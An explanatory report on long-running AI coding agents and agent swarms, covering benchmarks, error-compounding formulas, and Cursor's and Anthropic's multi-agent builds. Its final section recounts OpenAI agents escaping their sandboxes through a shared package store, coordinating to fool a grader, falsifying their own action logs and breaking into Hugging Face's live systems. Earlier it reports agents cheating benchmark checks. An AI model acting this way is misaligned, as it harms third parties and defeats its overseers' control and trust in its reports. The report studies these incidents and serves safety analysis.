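The time horizon is meant to measure how difficult the work is, rather than how long the agent runs. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR, a research organisation, calculates it. METR first estimates how long each of its tasks takes a human expert. It then fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from that time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance falls to one half. An agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would succeed about half the time on tasks that take an expert 12 hours, whether the agent itself ran for 20 minutes or two days.

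METR warns that it may skip some releases, and it doesn't seem to have published a time horizon for K2.6 or K3. That leaves public benchmarks, which may make open-weight models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, finds that public benchmarks understate the gap to closed models by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. The post acknowledges that its data are imperfect, and badly run hosts may exaggerate the gap on private tests. But Amazon's results fit the same pattern, with K3.1 Pro leading on a public test and trailing far behind on private tasks.

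### Scores on long software jobs

In *SWE-Marathon*, Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed independent results on long software jobs. They gave agents 20 large tasks, such as building a workplace chat service or writing a C compiler that behaves like an established one on about 900 programs. They estimate that an expert would need 40 to 400 hours for each task, while the agents get 2 to 10. A submission counts only if it passes all the required checks, most of which the agent can't see.

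The team tried 13 combinations of model and harness five times on each task, for 1,300 runs. No combination solved more than 30%. Four of the models were open-weight: Kimi K2.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM 5.1 and MiniMax M2.7. K2.6 is the model that worked for 12 hours in Zig. With Moonshot's own harness, it solved 10.3% of the tasks in the runs where it repeated itself least, and fewer the more it repeated itself, so its overall rate with that harness can't have been above about 10%.

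Moonshot AI reports much higher scores on SWE-Marathon for the newer K3 and its rivals.

| Model | Type | Harness or origin of score | SWE-Marathon score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Open-weight | Claude Code | 42.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | Claude Code | 40.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | Codex | 39.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Closed | Claude Code | 35.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open-weight | GLM-5.2 release announcement | 13.0 |

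These numbers don't establish that K3 is the best of the five. Moonshot doesn't say how many attempts it made, but with five at each of the 20 tasks, a score of 42 would have a standard error of about 5 points, so K3's 3-point lead over GPT-5.6 Sol could easily be chance. The harnesses also differ, and a harness can greatly change a model's behaviour. Desai and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 used 12 times as many tokens in Codex as in a plain open-source harness. Fable 5 was at a further disadvantage because it fell back on 35% of the tasks, which usually means a weaker Claude model answered requests that Fable 5 had refused.

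We also can't compare Moonshot's scores directly with the original ones. Desai and colleagues ran Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, and it scored at most 30%, while Moonshot reports 40 for the same pairing. Moonshot used a later version of the tasks and adjusted the speed requirements for a different graphics chip, which may explain the difference. Even so, K3 is probably a large improvement on K2.6, since the gap between their scores (42 and 10) is much larger than the gap between the two Opus 4.8 results.

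On FrontierSWE, another test with tasks that take many hours, Moonshot reports 81.2 for K3, between Fable 5 at 86.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 71.3. GLM-5.2 scored 67.3, much closer to the leaders than it was on SWE-Marathon. So a single long test is a poor guide to how far apart these models are.

### How errors add up

Long runs are difficult partly because there are so many chances to go wrong. Suppose that each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and that a single error ruins the run. A run of n steps then succeeds with probability

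P = pⁿ

If steps fail independently, an agent with 99.9% reliability per step has about a 2% chance (0.999⁴⁰⁰⁰) of completing 4,000 steps without a failure. At 99.99% per step, the chance is about 67%. A 50% chance requires about 99.98% per step.

Real agents make far more mistakes than this and still sometimes finish. In the SWE-Marathon runs, between 8% and 13% of tool calls ended in an error, depending on the harness. At that rate a run of 4,000 calls would contain at least 320 errors, so most of them can't be fatal. The agent reads the error message, corrects the command and carries on.

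We can add repair to the formula. If an agent makes an error with probability e at each step, and notices and repairs a share c of its errors before they do lasting damage, then

P = (1 − e(1 − c))ⁿ

An agent that errs in 1% of its steps but repairs 99% of those errors has a 67% chance of success over 4,000 steps, the same as an agent that errs once in 10,000 steps and repairs nothing. Without repair, a 1% error rate would make success practically impossible. Developers can therefore improve long runs by helping agents notice their mistakes, even if the agents still make just as many.

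Mistakes are easiest to notice when a program returns a clear score. In the Zig run, K2.6 could measure the speed after each change and undo any change that made the program slower. A bad idea then wastes some time but doesn't spoil the result. Both K2.6 coding runs and the kernel test worked this way. They are good evidence that the models can keep searching for improvements for many hours, but weaker evidence that they could complete 4,000 steps that all depend on one another.

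Chip design software also returns errors early. *ChipOmni* (2026) describes an agent that took a processor from a written specification to a finished layout without human help. Before the agent reached the layout, feedback exposed a tool that had timed out, syntax errors in the start-up code and contradictory assignments in the circuit description.

Tests miss what they don't cover, however. One agent's chat service in SWE-Marathon passed all the checks on its internal workings. When a second agent opened the service in a browser, it found that users couldn't get past the registration window. Desai and colleagues also had GPT-5.5 classify 526 failed runs. In about 42% the submitted code didn't work, and in another 31% the agent ran out of time. Nearly all the failures, 524 of the 526, showed signs of weak checking, meaning that better tests of its own might have alerted the agent before it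 submitted. (A model assigned these labels, so the exact shares are uncertain.)

An agent working towards a clear score may also cheat. In 10.2% of the runs, the agent submitted work designed to get around the checks. The benchmark's defences caught all 132 of these, though others may have gone undetected. GPT-5.5 did this in 26% of its runs, Claude Opus 4.7 in 0.5%, and the open-weight MiniMax M2.7 in none. An operator whose tests are weaker than the benchmark's could mistake such a submission for a success.

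### Losing track

Agents often get worse as the record of the session grows, a problem that *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls context rot. The formulas leave this out because they assume that step 3,000 is no harder than step 30. In one SWE-Marathon run, an agent made the same tool call 877 times in a row. With the plain harness, 32% of all tool calls exactly repeated an earlier one, and that harness also accounted for 63 of the 83 timeouts examined in detail.

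Condensing the record may not help. In that harness, none of the 71 runs with a summary succeeded, compared with 8.9% of the others. The summaries may not have caused the failures, because hard tasks fill the context window more often. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that condensing is as harmless in programming as it was in K3's web searches.

Fox and colleagues used a harness that writes every observation and action to a log file, which the agent searches with code whenever it needs something. On a set of puzzle games with undisclosed rules, agents running on three closed models scored an average of 18 percentage points higher with the log than without it. In one game, the agent wrote a script that replayed its past moves and compared the results with what it had expected, which exposed a mistake in its understanding of the rules. The log is part of the harness, so an operator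 can add one to an open-weight model without retraining it. However, a large software project may not record every result as clearly as a game does.

### How often it works

Someone who leaves an agent running overnight needs to know how often it succeeds, which can't be judged from the best of many runs. Moonshot published results for K2.6 on Claw Eval, a test of agent tasks in which each model tries every task three times. K2.6 succeeded at least once on 80.9% of the tasks, but all three times on only 62.3%.

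| Model | At least one success in three | Three successes in three | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 80.9 | 62.3 | 18.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 75.4 | 52.3 | 23.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.4 | 70.4 | 12.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 78.4 | 60.3 | 18.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.9 | 57.8 | 25.1 |

K2.6 therefore failed all three times on about 19% of the tasks and gave mixed results on another 19%. It succeeded once or twice on each mixed task, so its success rate for a single try must be between 68.5% and 74.7%. A company that showed only its model's successful tries on mixed tasks would mislead viewers about the model's reliability without saying anything false.

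Closed models can be unreliable too. K2.6 was more consistent than the closed Gemini 3.1 Pro but less consistent than Claude Opus 4.6, which solved almost the same share of tasks at least once. Claw Eval doesn't measure how these rates change over 12 hours. If errors accumulate as they do in the formulas, the results of longer runs should vary more.

### Long runs and large swarms

Moonshot's announcements describe long coding runs and large swarms, but no long coding run by a large swarm. The examples for K2.6's swarm are research reports, spreadsheets, CVs and simple web pages for 30 shops in Los Angeles, all of which can be split into separate pieces. For K3, the company mentions more than 20 sub-agents working at once on an analysis of gravitational waves.

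The closest cases to long-running swarms of open-weight agents used closed models, and some of the teams were small. In another run in *Evolving Agent Teams*, a supervising agent expanded the team from one agent to three, then settled on two. Anthropic and Cursor have published larger software projects built by many agents.

The 300 agents in Moonshot's swarm probably share 4,000 steps, only about as many as the single agent took in Zig. Moonshot's figures therefore can't be combined to mean that 300 agents programmed for 12 hours.

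## When does adding agents help with software?

In 2026 Cursor, which sells a code editor with built-in agents, used swarms to write a web browser and a database, and Anthropic used 16 agents to write a compiler. These projects show that many agents can produce large programs, but not whether the extra agents were worth the money, because none of the three included a graded comparison with a single agent. Other researchers have made that comparison, mostly with closed models, and found that extra agents usually add little and cost a lot.

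### A browser from hundreds of agents

*Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, by Lin, describes Cursor's first design, in which all the agents had equal status and coordinated through one shared file. Each agent read the file to see what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated its status. A lock was supposed to stop two agents from claiming the same task, but agents held locks too long, did not release them, or failed while holding them. Twenty agents worked at the speed of two or three because they spent most of their time waiting.

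Cursor then replaced the locks with a simpler rule. Any agent could read the file, and a write failed only if the file had changed since that agent last read it. This was more robust, but no agent took responsibility for the difficult tasks. The agents made small, safe changes instead, and work continued without progress.

The design that worked gave agents separate roles. Planners explore the code and create tasks, and can start more planners for particular areas. Workers each take one task, finish it and submit the change without coordinating with other workers. At the end of each cycle, a judge agent decides whether to continue, and the next cycle starts fresh. Cursor also tried an integrator agent to control quality and resolve conflicts, but removed it because it delayed the other agents.

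Hundreds of agents worked on the browser for close to a week and wrote over a million lines of code in 1,000 files. Cursor's *Agent swarms and the new model economics* (Lin, 2026) reports a total of trillions of tokens but gives no cost in dollars. It calls the browser a proof of concept that "fell far short of polished software". Fortune (2026) was more optimistic six months earlier, in January, when it took the experiment as a hint of a near future in which AI takes on entire projects.

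### A compiler without an orchestrator

Anthropic's project used fewer agents and less organisation. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 instances of the closed model Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a program that translates C code into machine code. Each agent worked on its own copy of the project. It claimed a task by creating a text file named after the task, did the work, merged in the other agents' changes, submitted the result and deleted the file. The harness then started a new session with an empty context window. There was no orchestrator, and the agents could not message each other.

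Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, the agents wrote a 100,000-line compiler for just under $20,000. It can build Linux for three kinds of processor and passes 99% of most compiler test suites. Willison (2026) reports that Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler framework LLVM, reviewed the code and was generally impressed.

The compiler still can't replace an ordinary one. It uses GCC, an established compiler, for one early stage of starting Linux on x86 machines, because its own output was nearly twice the permitted size. Its assembler and linker, which turn compiled code into a finished program, were still buggy. The code it generates is less efficient than what GCC produces with all optimisation switched off. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these faults but didn't fully succeed, and new features and fixes often broke parts that had worked.

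Adding agents helped only while there were separate problems to solve. With hundreds of failing tests, each agent could pick a different one. Compiling the Linux kernel was a single large task, so all 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's changes.

Carlini got the agents making progress again by splitting the task artificially. A new test program compiled most of the Linux files with GCC and only a random selection with the agents' compiler. If the result worked, the fault was not in that selection. If it failed, the test program could narrow down the fault by compiling more of the files with GCC. Each agent could then fix a different bug in different files. This method depended on having a finished compiler to compare with, and someone writing an entirely new kind of program would have no equivalent.

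### SQLite, built by two swarms

In July 2026 Cursor retried a job that its browser-era swarm had struggled with, rebuilding the small database engine SQLite in another programming language. The agents got the 835-page manual but not the original code, its tests, the program or internet access. Cursor gave an old and a new version of its swarm the same models and the same amount of time. It graded the results with a test suite that it never mentioned to the agents, made up of millions of database queries with known answers. Its staff then checked the code for cheating.

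After four hours, the new swarm passed 73% to 85% of the suite, depending on the models, while the old swarm passed 11% to 77%. Every version of the new swarm later reached 100%. The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* gives the cost of each combination.

| Planner | Worker | Cost | Result on the hidden suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Composer 2.5 | $1,339 | 100% |
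| Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.5 | $1,928 | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Composer 2.5 | $2,234 | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | $10,565 | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, alone | – | $5,153 | Graded only informally |
| Claude Fable 5, alone | – | $20,057 | Graded only informally |

Cursor sells the product it was testing. Composer is Cursor's own model, and Grok comes from the group that bought Cursor, so the three cheapest combinations all include a model Cursor has an interest in promoting. Cursor also wanted to use GPT-5.6 Sol but dropped it after "runaway spirals", saying there was no time to adapt the instructions to such a new model. That is a fair reason, but the table therefore leaves out a combination that went badly. The suite also checks only whether answers are correct, so a perfect score doesn't show that the database is fast or that its data would survive a power cut.

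### How agents get in each other's way

The contest between the two swarms is most useful as a record of what goes wrong, because Cursor counted the collisions. The problems begin with locks, which Cursor's agents spent a long time waiting for. Carlini's agents also used locks but apparently avoided long waits, probably because an agent that found a task taken chose another, whereas Cursor's agents had to wait for access to one shared file.

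Merge conflicts are a problem even without locks. If two agents change the same lines in separate copies of a file, an agent has to combine the second version with the first, and meanwhile a third agent may submit another change. In the old swarm's run with Grok 4.5, agents submitted 68,000 changes in the first two hours and ran into more than 70,000 conflicts before Cursor paused the run. The new swarm had fewer than 1,000 conflicts in four hours.

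One remedy was to have a neutral agent settle each conflict. Cursor also built its own system for storing changes, which can handle about 1,000 a second. But the new Grok run submitted only about eight changes a minute, so the system's speed can't be the main reason for the improvement. The run mostly avoided creating conflicts.

Two planners can also independently build the same thing in different ways, which Cursor calls split-brain design. One planner might assign its workers a component for reading database queries, while another assigns the same component to its own workers under a different name. Both versions may work, but later changes then have to follow two sets of rules. The old Grok run divided its code into 54 packages, including three for SQL, the language of database queries. The new run settled on nine packages early and kept to them.

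According to The Decoder, Cursor now has agents record such decisions in shared design documents. Code that depends on a decision refers to the document, and the compiler checks that reference. Carlini dealt with duplication afterwards by having one agent find and merge repeated code.

Files that grow too large make conflicts worse because each addition gives more agents a reason to edit the same file. In the old run, 1,173 agents edited the busiest file, which had 7,771 conflicts, compared with 47 for the busiest file in the new run. Workers can now flag a bloated file, and an outside agent splits it up.

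Cursor also found that its agents avoided changing central code, a habit suited to working alongside people on an existing project. Cursor therefore let the agents break things on purpose when a repair required it.

Collisions between agents' changes are hardest to notice when they cause no merge conflict. For example, one agent writes a function that returns a list, while another writes code that expects a dictionary from it. The changes merge cleanly, but the combined code fails. *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (2026) finds such faults by running hidden tests on the combined code. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) argues that warning an agent about a clash comes too late because agents work in seconds. It proposes assigning agents separate parts of the code in advance and setting the order in which their changes are merged.

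In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026) measured how often two agents fail in this way. They wrote 155 pairs of requests that two developers might make separately. In 85 pairs, both requests affect the same code, and combining two correct solutions breaks something. In the other 70, the two solutions have to share an interface. A single agent that saw both requests did far better than two agents that worked at the same time without knowing about each other.

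| Model and type of pair | One agent with both requests | Two agents at once |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, clashing requests | 62% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, shared interface | 86% | 57% |
| Open-weight models, clashing requests | 60% | 19% |
| Open-weight models, shared interface | 72% | 53% |

The open-weight figures are averages for Qwen3.8 Flash Next, DeepSeek V4 Flash and GLM 5.3 Flash, each run in two harnesses, so the problem also occurs in open-weight models. Telling an agent that it had a colleague made no significant difference, and letting the two exchange messages recovered only a small part of the loss while using more tokens. The agents usually wrote about the right things, but they read the messages too late, or agreed on a design and didn't follow it.

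The conditions in this test are harsher than in an ordinary swarm, where an orchestrator knows the whole task and can separate conflicting jobs. But sub-agents that report only to an orchestrator, as Kimi's do, are just as unaware of each other while they work. If the orchestrator misses a conflict, they are unlikely to notice it themselves.

### Expensive planners and cheap workers

A swarm with two roles has two bills:

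cost = planner tokens × planner price + worker tokens × worker price

Workers used at least 69% of the tokens in every SQLite run and over 90% in most, so their price matters. With GPT-5.5 in both roles, the planners cost about $1,190 and the workers $9,373. With Opus 4.8 planning and Composer 2.5 working, the planner cost about $930 and the workers $411.

Cursor's explanation is that a large task needs the best available model only at a few points, such as dividing up the work and making design decisions. Once the planner has turned these into explicit instructions, a cheaper model can follow them. Price explains only part of the gap between the two worker bills, though The Decoder attributes almost all of the gap to it. By The Decoder's own figures, the GPT-5.5 run used 14.7 billion tokens and the Opus and Composer run used 2.6 billion. Given the workers' minimum share of the tokens, GPT-5.5's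 workers must have used roughly four to eight times as many as Composer's. Their bill was 23 times higher, so price accounts for a factor of about three to six. The rest comes from using fewer tokens, and Cursor's test can't show whether that was due to Composer, Opus's planning or luck.

The choice of planner can also affect how much the workers cost. Fable 5 cost slightly less as a planner than Opus 4.8 because it used far fewer tokens, though its price per token was about twice as high. But the same Composer workers used several times as many tokens with Fable 5's plan as with Opus 4.8's, and cost over $1,300.

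Cursor built Composer 2.5, the closed in-house model for its own product, on Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5, and spent 85% of the model's computing budget on further training. Composer 2.5 costs $0.50 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens, an eighth of the list prices for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Other companies have good reasons to do the same. Workers read and write most of the text, so small differences in price add up. Their instructions are narrow, so a company can train the model further for that kind of work. Open weights allow that training and let the company choose the cheapest host. An open-weight model is therefore most likely to be used in a large software swarm as a worker directed by a closed model.

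The savings seem to depend on a worker that is nearly as good as the planner at writing code, not just on a low price. In *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol could delegate to GPT-5.6 Luna, a closed model with about a twentieth of Sol's input price. On two sets of programming tasks, the pair scored two points lower than Sol alone and cost more, though Luna also ran at a lower reasoning setting. Composer is also cheap, but its benchmark scores are close to those of Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

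### One agent against many

Testing whether extra agents help requires comparing them with a single agent that has the same tools and budget. Many favourable results come from comparisons that don't meet this condition. *LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems for Code Generation* (2026), a literature review, concludes that multi-agent systems outperform single models. But some of the studies it cites compare agents that have tools with a language model that has none, so the tools may account for much of the difference.

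*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares single agents with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, matching the total number of tokens. The agents used closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. One set, SWE-bench Verified, consists of real software faults to repair.

| Design | How the agents work together | Faults repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | – | 52.2% |
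| Hybrid | An orchestrator, plus messages between sub-agents | 51.1% |
| Centralised | An orchestrator directs sub-agents | 50.6% |
| Decentralised | Agents debate and reach a consensus | 49.4% |
| Independent | Agents work separately, and nothing compares their answers | 44.4% |

Each of the eight models tried only 20 faults with each design, so the first three differences from the single agent are too small to mean much, but none of the teams did better. Kim and colleagues also found that, across their tasks, adding agents tends to lower the score once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. Below that rate, adding agents still may not help. On a set of command-line tasks, a single agent scored 34.4% and a team with an orchestrator scored 27.8%.

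With a fixed budget, every message between agents takes tokens away from the work. Kim and colleagues fitted a formula for the number of turns T that a team of n agents needs:

T = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

Ten agents would need about 157 turns, while single agents averaged 7.2. With an average budget of 4,800 tokens, each turn would get about 30 tokens instead of nearly 670. The 157-turn figure extrapolates the formula well beyond its data, since most of the teams were small. The budget was also tiny next to the billions of tokens in the SQLite runs, so this result is weak evidence about a swarm whose operator is willing to pay for more.

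Lyu and colleagues tested that more realistic case by having agents build whole programs or code libraries with no spending limit. In one condition a single agent worked alone, and in the other it could start up to 20 sub-agents. The score is the share of hidden tests that the finished program passed, averaged over 30 randomly chosen tasks.

| Task set and model | One agent | With sub-agents | Cost, one agent | Cost, with sub-agents |
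|---|---|---|---|---|
| NL2Repo, GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.7 | 70.6 | $3.02 | $11.56 |
| ProgramBench, GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.2 | 77.4 | $5.69 | $18.32 |
| ProgramBench, GPT-6 Sol | 69.5 | 71.0 | $1.77 | $5.52 |
| ProgramBench, GPT-6.1 Sol | 79.5 | 84.2 | $5.50 | $14.30 |

Adding sub-agents raised scores by 1 to 5 points but cost about three to four times as much. At equal cost, the single agent did as well or better. The largest gain, 4.7 points, is less reliable than it looks because 2.5 of those points came from a single task. Sub-agents also saved hardly any time on ProgramBench, where GPT-5.6 Sol took about 40 minutes with or without them.

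The gains were larger on hard tasks. On 16 of them, Lyu and colleagues found that sub-agents raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score by 8.8 points and its cost by 275%. The agents could run the original program to check its behavior, but the single agent stopped as soon as its own narrow checks passed. When the team added a short instruction to examine the original program thoroughly before starting, the single agent scored 6.7 points higher and cost 50% more. So most of the benefit came from more checking, which didn't require a swarm.

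The same instruction did little for the two newer models. Better models may need less help from sub-agents, but it is too early to say that sub-agents are becoming unnecessary. Over the three generations, the average gain from sub-agents on these tasks fell from 8.8 to 6.0 to 2.8 points, while the median gain on the ten hard tasks in the random sample rose from 2.0 to 8.4 points.

Swarms did better in very long runs. On three hard tasks, the researchers told the agents to continue whenever they stopped, for up to 20 hours with a single agent and usually up to four hours with a swarm. At equal cost, the single agent led early, but the swarm overtook it on two tasks, though clearly on only one, and fell short on the third.

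The swarm does better partly because each sub-agent starts with an empty context window. When the team cleared a single agent's context every three hours, the agent made faster early progress than one that resumed its old session. One resumed session spent its first hour on the only open item in its notes. Lin suspects that Cursor's swarm also scales mainly because each agent has less to keep track of, and less because the agents work in parallel. An operator can get some of this benefit with one agent by restarting it with an empty context.

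None of these comparisons included a Kimi model. Kimi models learned to delegate through PARL, and nobody seems to have tested whether that training gives their swarms a larger advantage in software.

### How errors spread

When agents work independently and a program just joins their answers together, one agent's mistake goes straight into the result. An orchestrator can compare the answers first. Kim and colleagues report an "error amplification" of 17.2 for independent agents and 4.4 for teams with an orchestrator.

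The 17-fold amplification figure for independent agents is an estimate of the extra work that coordination failures cause, taken from records of the runs, rather than the increase in wrong answers. Failed tasks rose by a factor of only about 1.1 to 1.3. On SWE-bench Verified, for example, the failure rate went from 47.8% for a single agent to 55.6% for independent agents. The amplification figure also had no significant effect on success once the analysis controlled for other measures, such as efficiency.

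Adding agents also changed the kinds of error. Single agents failed to use something already established in 16% to 25% of cases, and an orchestrator cut this to 8.3%. But teams also made mistakes that a single agent can't make, such as misreading a message or doing the wrong share of the work. These mistakes rose from 1.8% with an orchestrator alone to 12.4% when sub-agents could also message each other.

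To catch errors, Cursor gave each reviewing agent different information. One reviewer received the full record of a worker's session, another only the finished output, and a third only the code of the whole project. None caught everything, but they missed different things, so the three together were more reliable. A reviewer that has read the worker's reasoning may accept its mistaken assumption, while one that sees only the result has to judge it independently.

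Adding reviewers does not by itself improve results. *When Single Agent Is Enough* (Li, Dam and Ahmed, 2026) compared single agents with teams of specialised agents at commenting on code and improving it, and found that the single agents did about as well and sometimes better. These findings make sense if reviewers help by having different information rather than different roles.

### Work that suits a swarm

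A swarm first needs a task with parts that agents can finish separately. In Kim and colleagues' tests, a team with an orchestrator scored 81% higher than a single agent on financial analysis, where one agent could study company filings while another read the news. On a planning game set in Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before, every kind of team scored 39% to 70% lower than a single agent. Software falls between these two cases. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, recommends a single agent until there is a clear phase of broad exploration to divide among several.

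An automatic test matters just as much, because no person could check changes as fast as a swarm makes them. The job is also easier when the agents are rebuilding something that already exists. Cursor's agents had a detailed manual for SQLite, and Carlini's could compare their compiler with GCC. In a similar project, 64 instances of Claude Fable 5 did most of the work of rewriting Bun, a tool for running JavaScript, in another language. According to The Decoder, they wrote over a million lines in 11 days for about $165,000. These successes are weaker evidence of how well swarms would build new products, because somebody first has to decide how a new product should behave.

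Mistakes also have to be easy to repair. The browser, the compiler and the SQLite copy were new programs that nobody depended on. When the old SQLite swarm became unmanageable, Cursor could pause it and lose only money. A swarm that changes a company's live database or sends messages to its customers may do damage that no later agent can undo, even if the work divides neatly and every test passes.

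## What have autonomous agents done that nobody asked for?

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's live systems while taking a test that had nothing to do with the company. This attack is the most thoroughly investigated case of a swarm going beyond its task. OpenAI published a technical report in August, and Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt published an independent account the same day, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. All the agents ran on closed models, so the attack is only indirect evidence about open-weight swarms.

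### The test and the isolation

The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can attack software. Each agent gets a program with a known flaw and must use it to obtain a secret string called the flag. Under the instructions, agents could use only the intended flaw, and any other route would count as a failure. OpenAI had switched off its cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous requests, to measure the models' full abilities.

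OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents from 7 July, some with budgets large enough to run for days. About 95% of those that later took part in the attack used an internal research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and for working with other agents. The rest used GPT-5.6 Sol. (These shares don't show that the internal model was more prone to attack, because they also depend on how many agents of each kind OpenAI started.)

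Each agent worked in a sandbox, a closed-off computer with no direct internet access, and was supposed to have no information about the others. But all the sandboxes fetched software from the same internal package store, and agents found they could leave notes for each other there.

Many ExploitGym tasks are probably impossible. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be attacked through the intended flaw, and OpenAI found that no model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks. The agent that set up the main message board had such a task. Its program threw away the output that was supposed to reveal the flag. The agent concluded that the task was impossible, noticed that other agents were using the same store, and posted a request for ideas on the evening of 8 July. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged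 over 70,000 messages and files.

### How the agents divided the work

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. According to Wijk and colleagues, they could have submitted it and received a perfect score. They didn't because they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that a grader would read the record of their actions and disqualify any flag obtained the wrong way. The agents then spent days trying to fool this grader, though OpenAI apparently didn't use one.

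One agent became the main coordinator of this effort, although nobody had appointed it. It had the same task as the board's founder and a much larger budget, so the founder sent it a file of notes. While active, it issued about a tenth of all the assignments on the board, and agents that accepted one often passed parts of it to others. Of 30 agents that the investigators sampled at random, nine had received work that originated with the coordinator. The assignments were mainly to replace the target programs with easier ones, alter the records of the agents' own actions, and interfere with the grading.

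Some experiments were likely to ruin the task of whichever agent ran them, so the coordinator told certain agents to recruit others that had little budget left. One volunteer agreed to an experiment, then tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent urged it to keep its promise, arguing that the volunteer had already lost its own chance of passing and that the result would help hundreds of others. The volunteer seems to have gone ahead. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached several results this way that no single agent of similar ability could have reached, even with a very long run.

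The agents often coordinated poorly. They adopted words such as HOLD and VETO to protect shared work, but one agent announced a risky step and gave the others only about 40 seconds to object. Another found that its work had been overwritten despite a HOLD. Cursor's first software swarms had similar collisions.

About 7% of the agents whose records the investigators studied also falsified parts of those records to show actions or results that had not occurred. The falsifications they found were small tests, and the agents reasoned about fooling the automated grader rather than people. OpenAI maintains that no attempt it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors read. But Wijk and colleagues counted at least 96 altered records among those OpenAI gave them, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's claim unless the monitors read a separate log.

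### The attack and its discovery

On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face logins that people had accidentally left on the public internet, and posted them to the board. The next morning it found a way to read private files on Hugging Face's servers. Hundreds of agents dropped their other projects and joined in. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during this period took part, and the total reached about 700. Several agents assigned others to particular "lanes" of the attack.

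According to OpenAI, the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, which process data for its live service. They obtained administrator-level access to one group of machines, read some private data and downloaded four private code repositories. They also proposed a change to Hugging Face's private source code, but it was never merged into the product. They got from a single worker to several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. Along the way they misused an account at another company and a customer's application at Modal, a cloud provider.

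The agents had shown similar behaviour since May, as the following timeline from the two investigations shows.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8–13 May | Agents in training, stuck on tasks that need files they can't reach, begin leaving notes in the package store |
| Around 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the store, and an OpenAI team observes use of the board |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the board, but on-call responders advise that the test need not stop |
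| 4–6 July | Agents' heavy use crashes the store; OpenAI finds that they had taken it over, and replaces it |
| 7–8 July | OpenAI restarts its cyber tests, and agents create a new board |
| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| 19–20 July | An alert about other agent activity leads OpenAI to connect its agents with the attack |

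The attack ended before OpenAI connected it to its own agents. Early on 12 July, many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment, probably because some outside process ended their runs. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day. A week later, OpenAI found that its agents had held the same stolen logins that Hugging Face had already replaced. It then shut down ExploitGym, disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages, and removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. By 25 July, it had stopped all training and use of the internal model.

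Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) criticised the company for missing or failing to act on the earlier signs. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of them could have prompted an earlier response. People had seen the board and the forbidden internet access in May and June, but the leaders responsible for incidents had not learned how significant the messages were.

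On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found keys and code left over from the earlier agents' runs and used them to regain administrator access to the package store.

### Why the agents joined in

Wijk and colleagues looked at 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. They had GPT-5.6 Sol read each agent's written reasoning and label every motive it found.

| Motive in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
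|---|---|
| Learning about the grader or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Obtaining shared infrastructure or logins | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

About 60 of the 100 seemed to focus mainly on the grader and about 30 on solutions or other agents' records. OpenAI instead emphasises that agents tried to cheat by finding the solutions online. Fortune (2026) gave the same explanation in July, before either investigation appeared. The grader was probably the main motive, because many agents were already confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution to steal. But the two motives overlap, since a record of an earlier attempt could reveal both a solution and how it had been graded. Fortune also quotes Adrien Carreira,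 a Hugging Face employee, who thought the agent "wasn’t trying to break things" and found it fairly cautious.

The agents knew they were acting outside their task. In the 10 to 30 records checked for this, investigators found no agent that mistook the attack for part of the test, and several agents wrote that it was out of scope or unethical. They seldom stopped because of this. One agent refused to take part. Another kept using stolen logins but chose not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines. A third asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset from a hijacked account, and dropped the idea when another agent vetoed it as social engineering (tricking people into giving access).

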